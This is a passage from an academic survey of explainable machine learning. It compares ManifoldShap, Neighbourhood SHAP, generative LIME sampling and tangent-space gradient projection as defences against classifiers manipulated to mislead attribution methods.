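JBshap multiplies the model's output by the data density, so its scores reflect both. ManifoldShap, proposed by Taufiq and colleagues, uses the density only to select queries. It fills in missing features as marginal removal does, discards every query outside a chosen region $\mathcal Z$, and averages the model's outputs over the rest. The model's behaviour outside $\mathcal Z$ therefore does not affect the scores, but the shape of the region does, and features that the model ignores can again receive credit.

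### Discarding the unrealistic queries

The value function is a ratio of two averages over the same draws:

$$v(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\mathbb 1\{(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\}\bigr]}{\mathbb{P}\bigl((x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\bigr)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 for a query inside the region and 0 for any other, so the denominator is the share of queries that survive. (A more general version draws the missing values from a distribution that allows for causal relations among the features.)

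For the two home-ownership columns, let $\mathcal Z$ contain only the common records $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and take $f=x_1$ at $(1,1)$. With nothing known, half of the surviving queries are $(0,0)$ and half are $(1,1)$, so $v(\emptyset)=0.5$. With only the second column known, marginal removal queries $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ equally often. ManifoldShap discards $(0,1)$, which leaves $v(\{2\})=1$. The other two values are also 1, and the scores are

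$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25.$$

The model $g=x_2$ gets the same scores, because it returns the same outputs as $f$ on both records in the region.

The explained input must lie in $\mathcal Z$, because when every feature is known, the only query is the input itself. An applicant with the mixed record $(1,0)$ therefore gets no explanation.

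Taufiq and colleagues use either the density region $\mathcal D_\epsilon$, where $p(x)>\epsilon$, or the mass region $\mathcal P_\alpha$, which is the density region with the highest threshold that still contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the probability. They prove that no region with as much probability as $\mathcal P_\alpha$ has a smaller volume. But volume depends on the scale used for each feature. If the features are independent and expressed as percentiles, all regions with a share $\alpha$ of the probability have the same volume.

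### What the restriction guarantees

Under the density-weighted definition, ManifoldShap on $\mathcal D_\epsilon$ is strong T-robust with $T=1/\epsilon$. Write $\delta$ for the allowed difference between the models, since $\epsilon$ is now the density threshold. If $|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\delta$ everywhere, then inside the region, where $p(x)>\epsilon$,

$$|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\le\frac{\delta}{p(x)}\le\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}.$$

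Every surviving query lies inside the region, so the average over them can't change by more than $\delta/\epsilon$ either. A threshold of $\epsilon=0.05$ gives $T=20$. The ownership models have $\delta=0.01$, so replacing $f$ with $g$ can change $v(S)$ by at most 0.2, and in this case $v(S)$ doesn't change at all.

This bound is nearly useless when there are many features. In the earlier case of 100 independent standard normal features, the density at the centre is about $5\times10^{21}$ times that at a typical point. Suppose two models differ by 0.01 everywhere. The density at the centre determines $\delta$, and $\epsilon$ can't be much higher than the typical density if the region is to hold most of the data. The bound is therefore roughly $5\times10^{19}$ or more, although no average over queries can change by more than 0.01.

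Subspace T-robustness avoids this by dropping the density from the condition. A value function is T-robust on a region $\mathcal Z'$ if

$$\sup_{x\in\mathcal Z'}|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\le\delta\quad\text{implies}\quad|v_1(S)-v_2(S)|\le T\delta\text{ for every }S.$$

The models can differ by any amount outside $\mathcal Z'$. ManifoldShap satisfies the robustness condition with $T=1$ whenever $\mathcal Z'$ contains the explainer's region $\mathcal Z$, because the models then differ by at most $\delta$ at every remaining query. No Shapley score differs between the models by more than $2\delta$. In the example with 100 features, the bound on the difference in $v(S)$ is 0.01, and this bound is exact.

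The theorem requires the two models to agree everywhere the explainer can query them. If an engineer checks that they agree on the densest 99% of the data, but the explainer accepts queries from the densest 99.9%, the theorem doesn't apply.

Conditional removal fails the subspace version for every region that leaves out some of the data. It ignores changes outside the support, but a high-density region excludes part of the support, and conditional removal still queries the model on records there. To prove the failure, let $f_2$ equal $f_1$ inside $\mathcal Z'$ and exceed it by $K$ outside. The models agree on the region, so $\delta=0$, but the average prediction, $v(\emptyset)$, is higher for $f_2$ by $K\cdot\mathbb P(X\notin\mathcal Z')$. If the region holds 99.9% of the data and $K=1{,}000$, the difference is 1, and a larger $K$ increases it further. Marginal removal has the same $v(\emptyset)$,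 so it fails in the same way.

The failure is less serious for a model that returns probabilities, because $K$ can then be at most 1 and the average prediction moves by at most 0.001. Values with some features known can move further if those features make a record outside the region likely. For the ownership columns with $\mathcal Z'=\{(0,0),(1,1)\}$, the limit is 0.02. Conditional removal passes the test with $T=1$ if $\mathcal Z'$ is the whole support.

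When model queries are unrestricted, how much marginal SHAP scores reveal about a model depends on the shape of the data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that the scores can narrow down which function the model computes if the data cover the whole space, but not if all the data lie on a diagonal line. ManifoldShap can't use such a line as its region, because marginal draws land exactly on the line with probability zero, which would make the denominator of the ratio zero. The region therefore has to include some space around the data.

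### What happens to the Shapley properties

ManifoldShap keeps linearity, and its scores add up to $f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X\in\mathcal Z]$, the difference from the average prediction inside the region. In most cases of interest, it gives up the dummy property, which requires a feature the model ignores to score zero. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an ignored feature scores zero if the region is a box, which limits each feature separately, and the box excludes no values of that feature. But a box can exclude unusual values only one feature at a time. To exclude a 22-year-old with thirty years of service, it has to exclude everyone aged 22 or everyone with thirty years of service. A region that rules out impossible combinations has to make the allowed values of one feature depend on the values of others, and this dependence gives credit to an ignored feature.

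They defend this by defining a second model $h$ that equals $f$ inside the region and 0 outside. If the region's boundary depends on the feature that $f$ ignores, so does $h$. Nobody can distinguish the two models inside the region, so in their view it would be misleading to insist on a score of zero for that feature. Janzing and colleagues' reply to conditional removal also applies here, because someone who can run the program can tell $f$ from $h$ by querying it outside the region.

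A rule that averages the model over some distribution of queries can be subspace-robust on $\mathcal Z$ only if all its queries fall inside $\mathcal Z$. Taufiq and colleagues prove that no robust rule of this kind is closer to marginal removal than ManifoldShap, and conclude that ManifoldShap is the best robust approximation. They measure closeness by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. However, other rules tie with ManifoldShap on this measure, such as one that replaces each discarded query with the explained input. ManifoldShap does uniquely minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from marginal removal, because this divergence increases when the relative frequencies of the surviving queries change.

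### Tests against changes outside the region

In their simulation with a correlation of 0.85, Taufiq and colleagues also changed the original model, $f=x_1$, by adding $5x_2$ outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. They report a test error of zero for both models. The table shows how often each method ranked $x_2$ first across 500 points.

| Method | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
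| Marginal removal | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| RJBshap | about 20% | more than 10% |
| Conditional removal | more than 30% | more than 10% |

ManifoldShap did best on the changed model and second best on the original. The researchers used a neural network to estimate the region on which the models agree, and errors in classifying which queries lie inside it are a likely cause of the rise from 4% to 10%. Under the theorem, there would be no change if the explainer used exactly that region.

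They also tested 100, 200 and 500 features, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, and again changed the model outside the region. Marginal removal ranked the wrong feature first for over 90% of inputs. ManifoldShap ranked the right one first for more than 80%, while conditional removal and RJBshap did so for less than 50%.

The researchers also applied ManifoldShap to their altered classifier for COMPAS, the dataset of criminal-defendant records. Marginal removal, conditional removal and RJBshap each ranked an invented column first more often than race. But ManifoldShap ranked race first for most inputs and gave both invented columns a score of exactly zero. The results were similar on Communities and Crime, a dataset about US communities, with the percentage of white residents in place of race.

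This test favoured ManifoldShap because the explainer used the same estimated region as the people who altered the classifiers, whereas a real auditor would have to guess that region. The zero attributions also suggest that the region was quite loose. In the COMPAS data, an invented column can be 1 only for an African American defendant, so a tight region would exclude records that combine a 1 with another race. A known 1 in that column would then reveal the defendant's race, and the column would receive a nonzero attribution.

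### The price of a smaller region

A smaller region protects against more changes to the model, but it moves the scores further from how the model depends on its inputs. Suppose $f=x_1$, the correlation is again 0.85, and the explained input is $(1.5,1.5)$. If $\mathcal Z$ is the mass region with $\alpha=0.999$ and only $x_2=1.5$ is known, a query is kept only if its $x_1$ lies between −0.52 and 3.07. The kept values of $x_1$ average 0.50, whereas marginal removal would give 0. The unused feature $x_2$ therefore gets a score of 0.25, half of that average. The table repeats the calculation for smaller regions.

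| Share of the data inside $\mathcal Z$ | Queries kept when only $x_2$ is known | Scores $(\phi_1,\phi_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (marginal removal) | 100% | (1.50, 0) |
| 0.999 | 70% | (1.25, 0.25) |
| 0.99 | 54% | (1.14, 0.36) |
| 0.9 | 30% | (0.98, 0.52) |
| 0.8 | 19% | (0.92, 0.58) |
| Conditional removal | – | (0.86, 0.64) |

Even when the region leaves out only one record in a thousand, the unused feature gets a sixth of the credit. This happens because marginal removal creates many more unrealistic records than the data contain, so 30% of the queries fall outside the region.

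Taufiq and colleagues found the same pattern. At a correlation of 0.99, ManifoldShap and conditional removal gave very similar scores. In another simulation, the second feature followed a sine wave of the first. When the region held at least 85% of the data, ManifoldShap's scores for the unused feature stayed closer to zero than those from conditional removal. At 80%, ManifoldShap's scores were no longer centred on zero.

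The smaller region also leaves more people without an explanation. At $\alpha=0.8$, one person in five falls outside it, and these are the people with the most unusual records.

### When the region is wrong or few queries survive

The explainer needs a classifier to identify which queries lie in $\mathcal Z$. With few features, one can estimate the density by averaging small bumps centred on the training records, then use held-out data to set a threshold. For $\alpha=0.99$, 1% of the held-out densities fall below the threshold. The squared error of the density estimate shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $n$ records and $d$ features. Halving this error takes about three times as much data with two features and more than 11,000 times as much with 50.

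For larger problems, Taufiq and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, which gives a lower bound on its own estimate of the log-density. Keeping only points whose bound exceeds the threshold may exclude some high-density points but will not include low-density ones, provided the autoencoder's density is accurate. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, they train a classifier to separate real records from copies with randomly altered features. This is simpler, but they state neither a density threshold for the resulting region nor the share of the data it contains.

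Errors in the density estimate affect ManifoldShap less than RJBshap, because ManifoldShap uses the density only to determine which side of the threshold a point is on. In the 50-feature test on which RJBshap did poorly, ManifoldShap ranked the correct feature first for 78.5% to 80.2% of inputs with autoencoders of very different quality, and for 81.0% with the exact density. Nearly all of the remaining mistakes therefore come from restricting the queries, not from estimating the density.

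An error near the threshold can still change the attributions. For the ownership columns, a threshold just above 0.01 excludes the mixed records and gives both models $(0.25,0.25)$. If the threshold is just below 0.01, the mixed records are included and the scores return to $(0.5,0)$ for $f$ and $(0,0.5)$ for $g$. When the region wrongly includes unrealistic inputs, the scores again depend on off-manifold behaviour. It can also wrongly exclude realistic inputs, and the scores then miss behaviour that matters.

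ManifoldShap needs no more model evaluations than marginal removal, since both averages in the ratio use the same draws. But its precision depends on how many draws fall in the high-density region. If 19% do, the standard error is more than twice as large as it would be if all of them did. Suppose a dataset has ten independent pairs of columns, the two columns in each pair always agree, and one column of each pair is known. If a draw for the other ten columns has a 1/2 chance of matching each known value, it matches all ten with probability $1/2^{10}$, so about one record in a background of 1,000 is usable. With twenty pairs, about one draw in a million is usable.

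If only one query lands inside the region, $v(S)$ is the prediction for that record. If none does, the estimate is undefined because it divides zero by zero. Taufiq and colleagues' sampling algorithm avoids this by drawing until a query lands inside the region, but that could take millions of draws. Their results with 500 features don't show how serious this problem is, because a single shared factor produces all the correlations in that simulation. A draw is therefore likely to land inside the region whenever its shared factor is close to that of the explained input. Photographs can be inconsistent in many more ways, and halves of two different photographs almost never fit together.

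### Weighting queries by distance

Another way to keep queries realistic is to keep them close to the explained input, which is itself real. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which draws background records $x^i$ as marginal removal does and weights them by distance:

$$v(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f(x_S,x^i_{\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_{\bar S}-x^i_{\bar S}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

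Neighbourhood SHAP measures distance on the missing features, whereas the weighted-record estimator of Aas and colleagues, which the software package *shapr* (2025) implements, measures it on the known ones. To hide the 22-year-old applicant's one year in her job, the weighted-record estimator replaces it with values from other people of about her age. Neighbourhood SHAP uses values from people who have also been in their jobs for about a year, whatever their age, so the altered record is realistic because it has hardly changed.

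The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A very large $\sigma$ gives marginal removal. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, so do all the scores, because every replacement is nearly identical to the original value. Changing the bandwidth changes only the weights, so Ghalebikesabi and colleagues can plot the scores over a range of bandwidths without running the model again.

Classifiers trained to separate altered records from real ones on four datasets did much worse when the bandwidth was small. On a deceptive COMPAS model, an unrelated column had no effect on the Neighbourhood SHAP scores, and race got a larger share of the credit than under KernelSHAP. The COMPAS result covers only ten people and one bandwidth.

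However, Neighbourhood SHAP doesn't satisfy subspace T-robustness. Its exponential weights are never zero, so a large enough change to the model outside the region still changes the scores. The method also loses the dummy property for models when features are correlated, although Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note that the Shapley axioms hold for its value function. An example is the ownership model $f=x_1$ at $(1,1)$ with $\sigma=1$. When neither column is known, records close in both columns get more weight, and the average prediction is 0.88. When the second column is known, the weights depend only on the first column, and the average falls to 0.73. The unused second column gets half of this difference, so the scores are $(0.20,-0.07)$ for $f$ and $(-0.07,0.20)$ for $g$.

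A smaller bandwidth reduces the gap between the models mainly by shrinking all the scores. At $\sigma=0.5$, the scores are $(0.009,-0.009)$ for $f$ and $(-0.009,0.009)$ for $g$. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest dividing the scores by the sum of their absolute values to compare them across bandwidths. This gives $(0.52,-0.48)$ for $f$ and $(-0.48,0.52)$ for $g$, so the two models look completely different again.

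The stronger argument for Neighbourhood SHAP is that it explains a prediction relative to similar inputs. In one example, a model predicts daily bicycle rentals, which usually rise with temperature. For a very hot day, marginal removal gave temperature a positive score because the day was warmer than average. Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a negative score. Among days with similar temperatures, rentals fell slightly as it got hotter (a correlation of −0.08, against +0.47 over all days). *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes more generally that a different background distribution defines a different value function. The two temperature scores are therefore correct values of different quantities.

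*Local Spatial TreeSHAP* (2026) applies the same idea to geographic data. It explains a model of flood resilience by comparing each place with a reference distribution that gives nearby places more weight, with the same weights used to train the local model. It aims to compare each place with relevant conditions, but geographic closeness alone doesn't guarantee that a mixture of two places is realistic.

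Distance weighting works best where the data are dense. In sparse regions, a small bandwidth gives few records significant weight, so the scores become noisy. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also warn that Euclidean distance can be misleading when there are many features.

### Better samples for LIME

LIME weights samples by their distance from the explained input, but the samples can still be unrealistic. By default, it draws samples for tabular data from a normal distribution (*Green LIME*, 2025). *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) replaces this distribution with a generative adversarial network that produces new records with the same categorical values as the explained input. The network's discriminator then removes the least realistic samples. Like the region in ManifoldShap, this filter restricts model queries to more realistic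 inputs.

They tested the filter on classifiers that depend on one sensitive feature but are designed to keep ordinary LIME from detecting this. The table shows how often the explanation ranked the sensitive feature first when the filter was used.

| Dataset | Ordinary LIME | Generated samples, deceiver doesn't have the generator | Generated samples, deceiver has the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
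| COMPAS (9 features) | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German credit (9 features) | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| Communities and Crime (100 features) | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

The method exposes the deception on COMPAS but mostly misses it on Communities and Crime. Even there, the sensitive feature reached the top ten in 84% of explanations with the filter, compared with 31% without it. The last column shows that realistic-looking samples are a weaker defence once the deceiver can study them. Saito and colleagues leave a theoretical bound to future work.

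Other versions keep LIME's usual samples but change their weights. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, weight each sample by an estimate of how typical it is of the data. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists other variants that draw samples from autoencoders or Gaussian mixtures, or replace words with similar ones.

For images, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, let a generator alter the whole picture instead of filling in separate patches. Features that occur together, such as hair over several parts of a portrait, then change together. No patch is simply present or absent any more, so they replace LIME's ones and zeros with a number between 0 and 1 for each patch,

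$$r_i=1-\frac{\text{distance between the original and altered patch}}{\text{largest possible distance}},$$

and fit the linear model to these numbers.

They tested this on a network that recognises hair colour in portraits of celebrities, and measured how far the altered images were from the training data in another network's internal representation. Real portraits scored 413. Images from their two generators scored 398 and 415, images with greyed-out patches 611 and images with blacked-out patches 717. Unrelated photographs of animals and vehicles scored 640, so by this measure they were closer to the training data than the blacked-out portraits were. Images with each patch replaced by its average colour scored 423, almost as well as the generators' images, but were less diverse. The faster generator took about 5 seconds to produce 1,000 samples and the slower one took 35, compared with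 2 seconds for ordinary LIME.

Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains the model and the data together. If every blond celebrity had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eyes together, and both would receive attribution even if the network used only hair. They see this as useful for finding spurious correlations, but it is also a loss of fidelity, the same one that ManifoldShap has when its region is narrow.

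For text, *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write fluent variations of a sentence instead of deleting words. The variations are meant to change one feature at a time so that the linear fit remains meaningful. The paper describes them as staying on the data manifold, but whether they do again depends on how closely they resemble the classifier's training text.

Generators also need a test of their own. As of July 2026, Sarpong and Commey list the choice of test as an open problem. They doubt that standard measures, such as the likelihood a generator gives to real data, are right for a generator used only to supply an explainer with queries.

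## Gradient attributions and directions off the manifold

Data that lie on a thin surface determine a model's slopes along that surface but not its slopes in other directions, and a gradient attribution combines both. ("Manifold" means a thin surface throughout this section.)

A gradient requires continuous features, so suppose a lender's two columns now record each applicant's income as reported by two different sources. Because the columns always agree, all the data lie on the line $x_1=x_2$. The models $f=x_1$ and $g=x_2$ make the same prediction for every applicant, but their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

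### The part of the gradient that the data determine

Each gradient is the sum of a part along the line and a part perpendicular to it:

$$(1,0)=(0.5,0.5)+(0.5,-0.5),\qquad (0,1)=(0.5,0.5)+(-0.5,0.5).$$

The models share the part along the line, and their perpendicular parts are opposites.

The same split works for a curved surface with $k$ dimensions in a space of $d$ features. If $q_1,\dots,q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space at $x$, then

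$$\nabla f(x)=P\,\nabla f(x)+(I-P)\,\nabla f(x),\qquad P=\sum_{j=1}^k q_jq_j^\top,$$

where the matrix $P$ projects onto the tangent space. When a point moves along a curve $\gamma(t)$ in the surface, the model's output changes at the rate $\nabla f\cdot\gamma'(t)$. Two models with the same outputs everywhere on the surface must have the same rate on every such curve, so $P\,\nabla f$ is the same for both.

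Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that one can extend any smooth function on the surface to the whole space with any smoothly varying perpendicular slopes. Near any point on the surface, one can pick coordinates $u$ along the surface and $w$ away from it, with $w=0$ on the surface. Adding $v(u)\cdot w$ to the function leaves its values on the surface unchanged and adds the slopes $v$ in the perpendicular directions there. The full proof joins these local pieces smoothly.

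Images have far more directions perpendicular to the surface than along it. Anders and colleagues scale gradients so that every component lies between −0.5 and 0.5. They then show that for any target attribution, some model makes the original predictions on the surface but has a gradient whose mean squared error from the target is at most $k/d$, where $k$ is the dimension of the surface and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The perpendicular components match the target exactly, and each of the $k$ others adds at most 1 to the sum of squared errors. For 784-pixel pictures of clothing, they estimated that the surface has 30 dimensions, which gives a bound of 0.038.

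The scaling matters here, because it applies to components measured along axes aligned with the surface. A network could have such steep slopes along the surface that they outweigh all the others. How much of a real gradient is perpendicular is therefore a question for measurement. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure the fraction of an attribution $E$ that lies in the tangent space:

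$$\frac{\|P E\|}{\|E\|},\qquad\text{which is about }\sqrt{k/d}\text{ for a random vector.}$$

On a set of digit images with $k=10$ and $d=1{,}024$, the random value is 0.1, and the gradients of an ordinary network averaged 0.31, so only about 10% of a gradient's squared length lay along the surface. The average squared slope per direction was about 11 times as large along the surface as perpendicular to it, but most of the squared length was still perpendicular because there were 101 times as many perpendicular directions.

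### Projecting onto the tangent space

Anders and colleagues propose reporting only the projected gradient, $P\,\nabla f$. Both income models then get $(0.5,0.5)$, as does any other model that agrees with them on the line, so the method satisfies strong implementation invariance. As with conditional removal, the drawback is that the column $f$ ignores gets half the credit.

The equal split is a convention, because the data determine the slope along the line but not how to divide it between the columns. Projection gives the shortest vector with the correct slope, and which vector is shortest depends on the units. Suppose the second source records income in smaller units, so that its numbers are ten times bigger. The data then lie along the direction $(1,10)$. If we multiply each projected slope by the feature's value, an applicant whose income was originally 1 in both columns has scores of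 $(0.01,0.99)$ instead of $(0.5,0.5)$, for both models. Without projection, the same calculation gives $(1,0)$ for $f$ in either unit. The choice of units matters less for images, whose pixels share a scale, than for tables of ages and incomes.

In practice, the tangent space has to be estimated. Anders and colleagues use two methods, one of which, for handwritten digits and clothing, finds an image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fits a flat 30-dimensional surface to them. This method fails on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 because an image's nearest neighbours there are not slightly altered versions of it.

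For those photographs, the researchers train an autoencoder. The matrix of derivatives $\partial D/\partial z$ of its decoder $D$ maps small changes in the code $z$ to small changes in the image. A singular value decomposition ranks the image directions by how strongly the code affects them, and the top $k$ serve as the tangent space. These directions are exact if the autoencoder reconstructs every image perfectly and decodes every code to a point on the surface, but a real autoencoder isn't guaranteed to do either. The method took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and the researchers describe the larger ImageNet dataset as computationally demanding and challenging.

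*On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) describes another estimator. It searches for directions that fit the global structure of the data and is meant to be more robust than fitting a flat surface locally.

An error in the estimated tangent space leaves part of the perpendicular gradient in the projection. For example, the model $11x_1-10x_2$ equals $f$ on the line $x_1=x_2$ but has a steep slope perpendicular to it. Projecting the model's gradient onto the correct tangent direction, at 45 degrees, gives $(0.5,0.5)$. If we estimate the direction as 50 degrees, the result is $(-0.38,-0.45)$, and both signs are wrong.

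Anders and colleagues tested projection on networks they had altered to have misleading gradients. The altered networks stayed within one percentage point of the original accuracy, but their attribution maps closely resembled an unrelated picture. After projection, the maps of the original and altered networks looked similar and had less visual noise. The researchers then tried directly to make the projected maps misleading and had much less success, though the maps changed somewhat.

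### Whether attributions along the surface explain more

Bordt and colleagues make a broader claim, which they call the manifold hypothesis for gradient-based explanations. They propose that attributions are more structured and explain more when a larger fraction of each lies in the tangent space. They reason that an attribution perpendicular to that space points towards unnatural images, so a person would struggle to make sense of it.

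To test this on images with a known tangent space, they trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, generated new digits from random codes, and labeled them with a second network. These images lie exactly on a ten-dimensional surface, and the decoder's derivatives give its tangent spaces. They also enlarged the digits to make a higher-dimensional version. For handwritten letters, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and retina scans, they used an autoencoder's reconstructions of the original images. All the test images therefore came from an autoencoder and may be simpler than real ones.

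The researchers compared the plain gradient with integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and input × gradient (which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value). The plain gradient was generally the least aligned with the tangent space, though still better than chance. On the digits, alignment averaged 0.40 for input × gradient and 0.31 for the plain gradient. Input × gradient scored higher than the plain gradient in nine of ten repetitions with new autoencoders and networks.

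The comparison with chance is doubtful for the X-rays. Bordt and colleagues give a chance value of 0.20, but their reported 7,168 code dimensions and 57,344 pixels imply 0.35.

They then asked 30 students, most with no experience of machine learning, to compare pairs of attribution maps.

| Question | Maps compared | Mean fractions in tangent space | Choices for the less and more aligned map | No difference |
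|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which better highlights the object? (CIFAR-10) | Gradient and input × gradient | 0.27 and 0.43 | 36 and 217 | 47 |
| Which is more structured? (digits) | Perpendicular part and tangent part | 0 and 1 | 0 and 580 | 20 |
| Which is more structured? (digits) | Two attributions for the same image | 0.32 and 0.38 | 143 and 315 | 142 |

The preferences are clear, but they concern how the maps look. The students had no way to judge whether a map correctly described the network. If a classifier recognises horses by the grass behind them, a correct map highlights the grass and would do badly on the question about the object. Input × gradient also has an advantage, because multiplying by pixel values can make the object's outline visible whatever the network does. Each student made 10 or 20 choices per task, so the choices are not independent and the reported p-values are too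 small.

Bordt and colleagues accept that alignment is not a sufficient test. They point out that a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, though it has nothing to do with the model. In another test, they removed the top-ranked pixels from the digits and retrained the network. Ranking the pixels by the tangent space worked better than ranking them by any attribution method, although the tangent space contains no information about the network. They therefore propose alignment as a necessary condition, to be combined with checks that an attribution depends on the model.

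One of their theorems makes even this weaker claim hard to accept. The theorem uses data on a closed curve that runs along the first axis for half its length and perpendicular to it for the other half. The label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. A two-layer network with the widest possible margin classifies every point correctly, and its gradient always points along the first axis. The gradient therefore lies in the tangent space for about half the points and is perpendicular to it for the rest.

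Bordt and colleagues conclude that accurate models need not have aligned gradients. But in this example the perpendicular gradients are informative, because the network uses only $x_1$. The projected gradient is zero on half of the curve, because small realistic changes there don't affect $x_1$. That value is correct for such changes, but it doesn't show the feature that determines every prediction.

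### Models that are stable off the manifold

Projection changes the attribution without changing the model. An alternative is to train a model whose gradient has little or no perpendicular part. *The Manifold-Index Model* (2026) studies models whose output depends only on the surface point that the input projects to, and shows that all their gradients lie in tangent spaces and so have no perpendicular part. For the income columns, $(x_1+x_2)/2$ is such a model. It makes the same predictions as $f$ and $g$ on the line, and its gradient is $(0.5,0.5)$ without any projection.

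Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect the direction of the gradient to how the model responds to noise. Let $u$ be random noise with independent normal components of standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that

$$\lim_{\sigma\to0}\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[f(x+(I-P)u)-f(x)\bigr]^2}{\mathbb E\bigl[f(x+u)-f(x)\bigr]^2}=\frac{\|(I-P)\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

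The left side is the model's mean squared response to perpendicular noise divided by its mean squared response to all the noise. The right side is the fraction of the gradient's squared norm that comes from its perpendicular component. For small noise, $f(x+u)-f(x)$ is approximately $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$, whose mean square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. Keeping only the perpendicular part of the noise gives $\sigma^2\|(I-P)\nabla f(x)\|^2$, and $\sigma^2$ cancels in the ratio.

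The ratio is 0.5 for $f=x_1$ and 0 for $f=(x_1+x_2)/2$. The gradient lies along the surface exactly when small steps off the surface do not affect the model's output. For larger steps, this equivalence also depends on how sharply the surface curves.

Several common training methods push models in this direction, even though they don't use the tangent space. One method adds a penalty $\lambda\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ to the usual training loss. Because the two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, the penalty splits into

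$$\lambda\|P\,\nabla f(x)\|^2+\lambda\|(I-P)\,\nabla f(x)\|^2.$$

Reducing the part of the gradient along the surface makes realistic inputs harder to tell apart, so the penalty can lower accuracy, but reducing the perpendicular part does not affect accuracy on the data. The effect is exact in a linear model, where penalising large weights during training makes the weights a combination of the training inputs. Every input on the income line is a multiple of $(1,1)$, so the two columns get equal weights. Srinivas and colleagues have no general proof for neural networks.

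They tested the idea by training networks on CIFAR-10 with different methods and different strengths of regularisation. An autoencoder supplied the tangent spaces, and the researchers measured how much the output changed when they added noise along the surface or perpendicular to it. The results fell into three ranges:

- With little or no regularisation, the networks were accurate but responded more to perpendicular noise than to noise along the surface.
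- With more regularisation, the response to perpendicular noise fell steadily while the response along the surface stayed roughly constant.
- With very strong regularisation, the response along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply with it.

Bordt and colleagues had found a related effect on the digits. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, raised the average fraction of the gradient in the tangent space from 0.31 to 0.68. Even then, slightly more than half of the squared gradient was perpendicular to that space. During ordinary training, the fraction rose quickly at first, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely.

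### Features that matter for the label

A gradient along the data manifold can still highlight irrelevant details. If a dog can appear in front of any background, changing the background keeps the picture realistic and therefore on the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the data manifold from a signal manifold. They divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of the label.

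They argue that the best possible classifier has gradients on the signal manifold. If the classes are equally common, its gradient for class $i$ is

$$\nabla\log p(y=i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y=i)-\sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid y=j).$$

The distractor contributes the same amount to $\nabla\log p(x\mid y=j)$ for every class. The probabilities in the sum add up to 1, so that contribution cancels and the gradient is zero on the background.

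The formula needs densities that exist off the surface, which the researchers obtain by adding noise to the data. The proof treats the gradients of these densities as tangent to the surface by definition, although a density generally also decreases with distance from the surface. Bordt and colleagues find that this causes no problem if the density decreases in the same way for every class, because the perpendicular terms then cancel, as the distractor does.

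To test the distinction, Srinivas and colleagues placed a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit and added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the irrelevant letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. This is better evidence than an attribution map that looks good, because the researchers knew which pixels mattered.

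Their other measure of alignment is less direct, because nobody knows the gradient of the best classifier for photographs. They compared each network's gradient with the direction that makes the image more probable under a diffusion model (an image generator), and scored the match with a measure of visual similarity that agrees well with human judgement. On CIFAR-10 and on small ImageNet pictures, the match was best for networks with an intermediate amount of regularisation. But the diffusion model's direction also includes the background, where the best classifier's gradient should be zero, so a good match does not show that a network has separated the signal from the distractor.

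The signal is also not always a separate part of the image. When the classes are many and varied, the background may help identify the class, so even the best classifier's gradient might not highlight the object.

Regularisation can remove much of the arbitrary part of the gradient. This helps someone building a model more than it helps an auditor, because a company that wants misleading attributions has no reason to train its model this way.

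### Integration paths that follow the data

Integrated gradients can use any path $\gamma$ from the baseline $b$ to the explained input, not just a straight line. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

The straight path from a black image to a photograph scales every pixel by the same factor, whereas pixels in real images vary together in more complicated ways.

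However, keeping the path on the data is not enough to make the scores robust. For the two income columns, the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ stays on the line, yet integrated gradients gives $(1,0)$ for $f$ and $(0,1)$ for $g$. The data determine the slopes along the path, and therefore the total of the scores, but not the separate partial derivatives used to compute each score.

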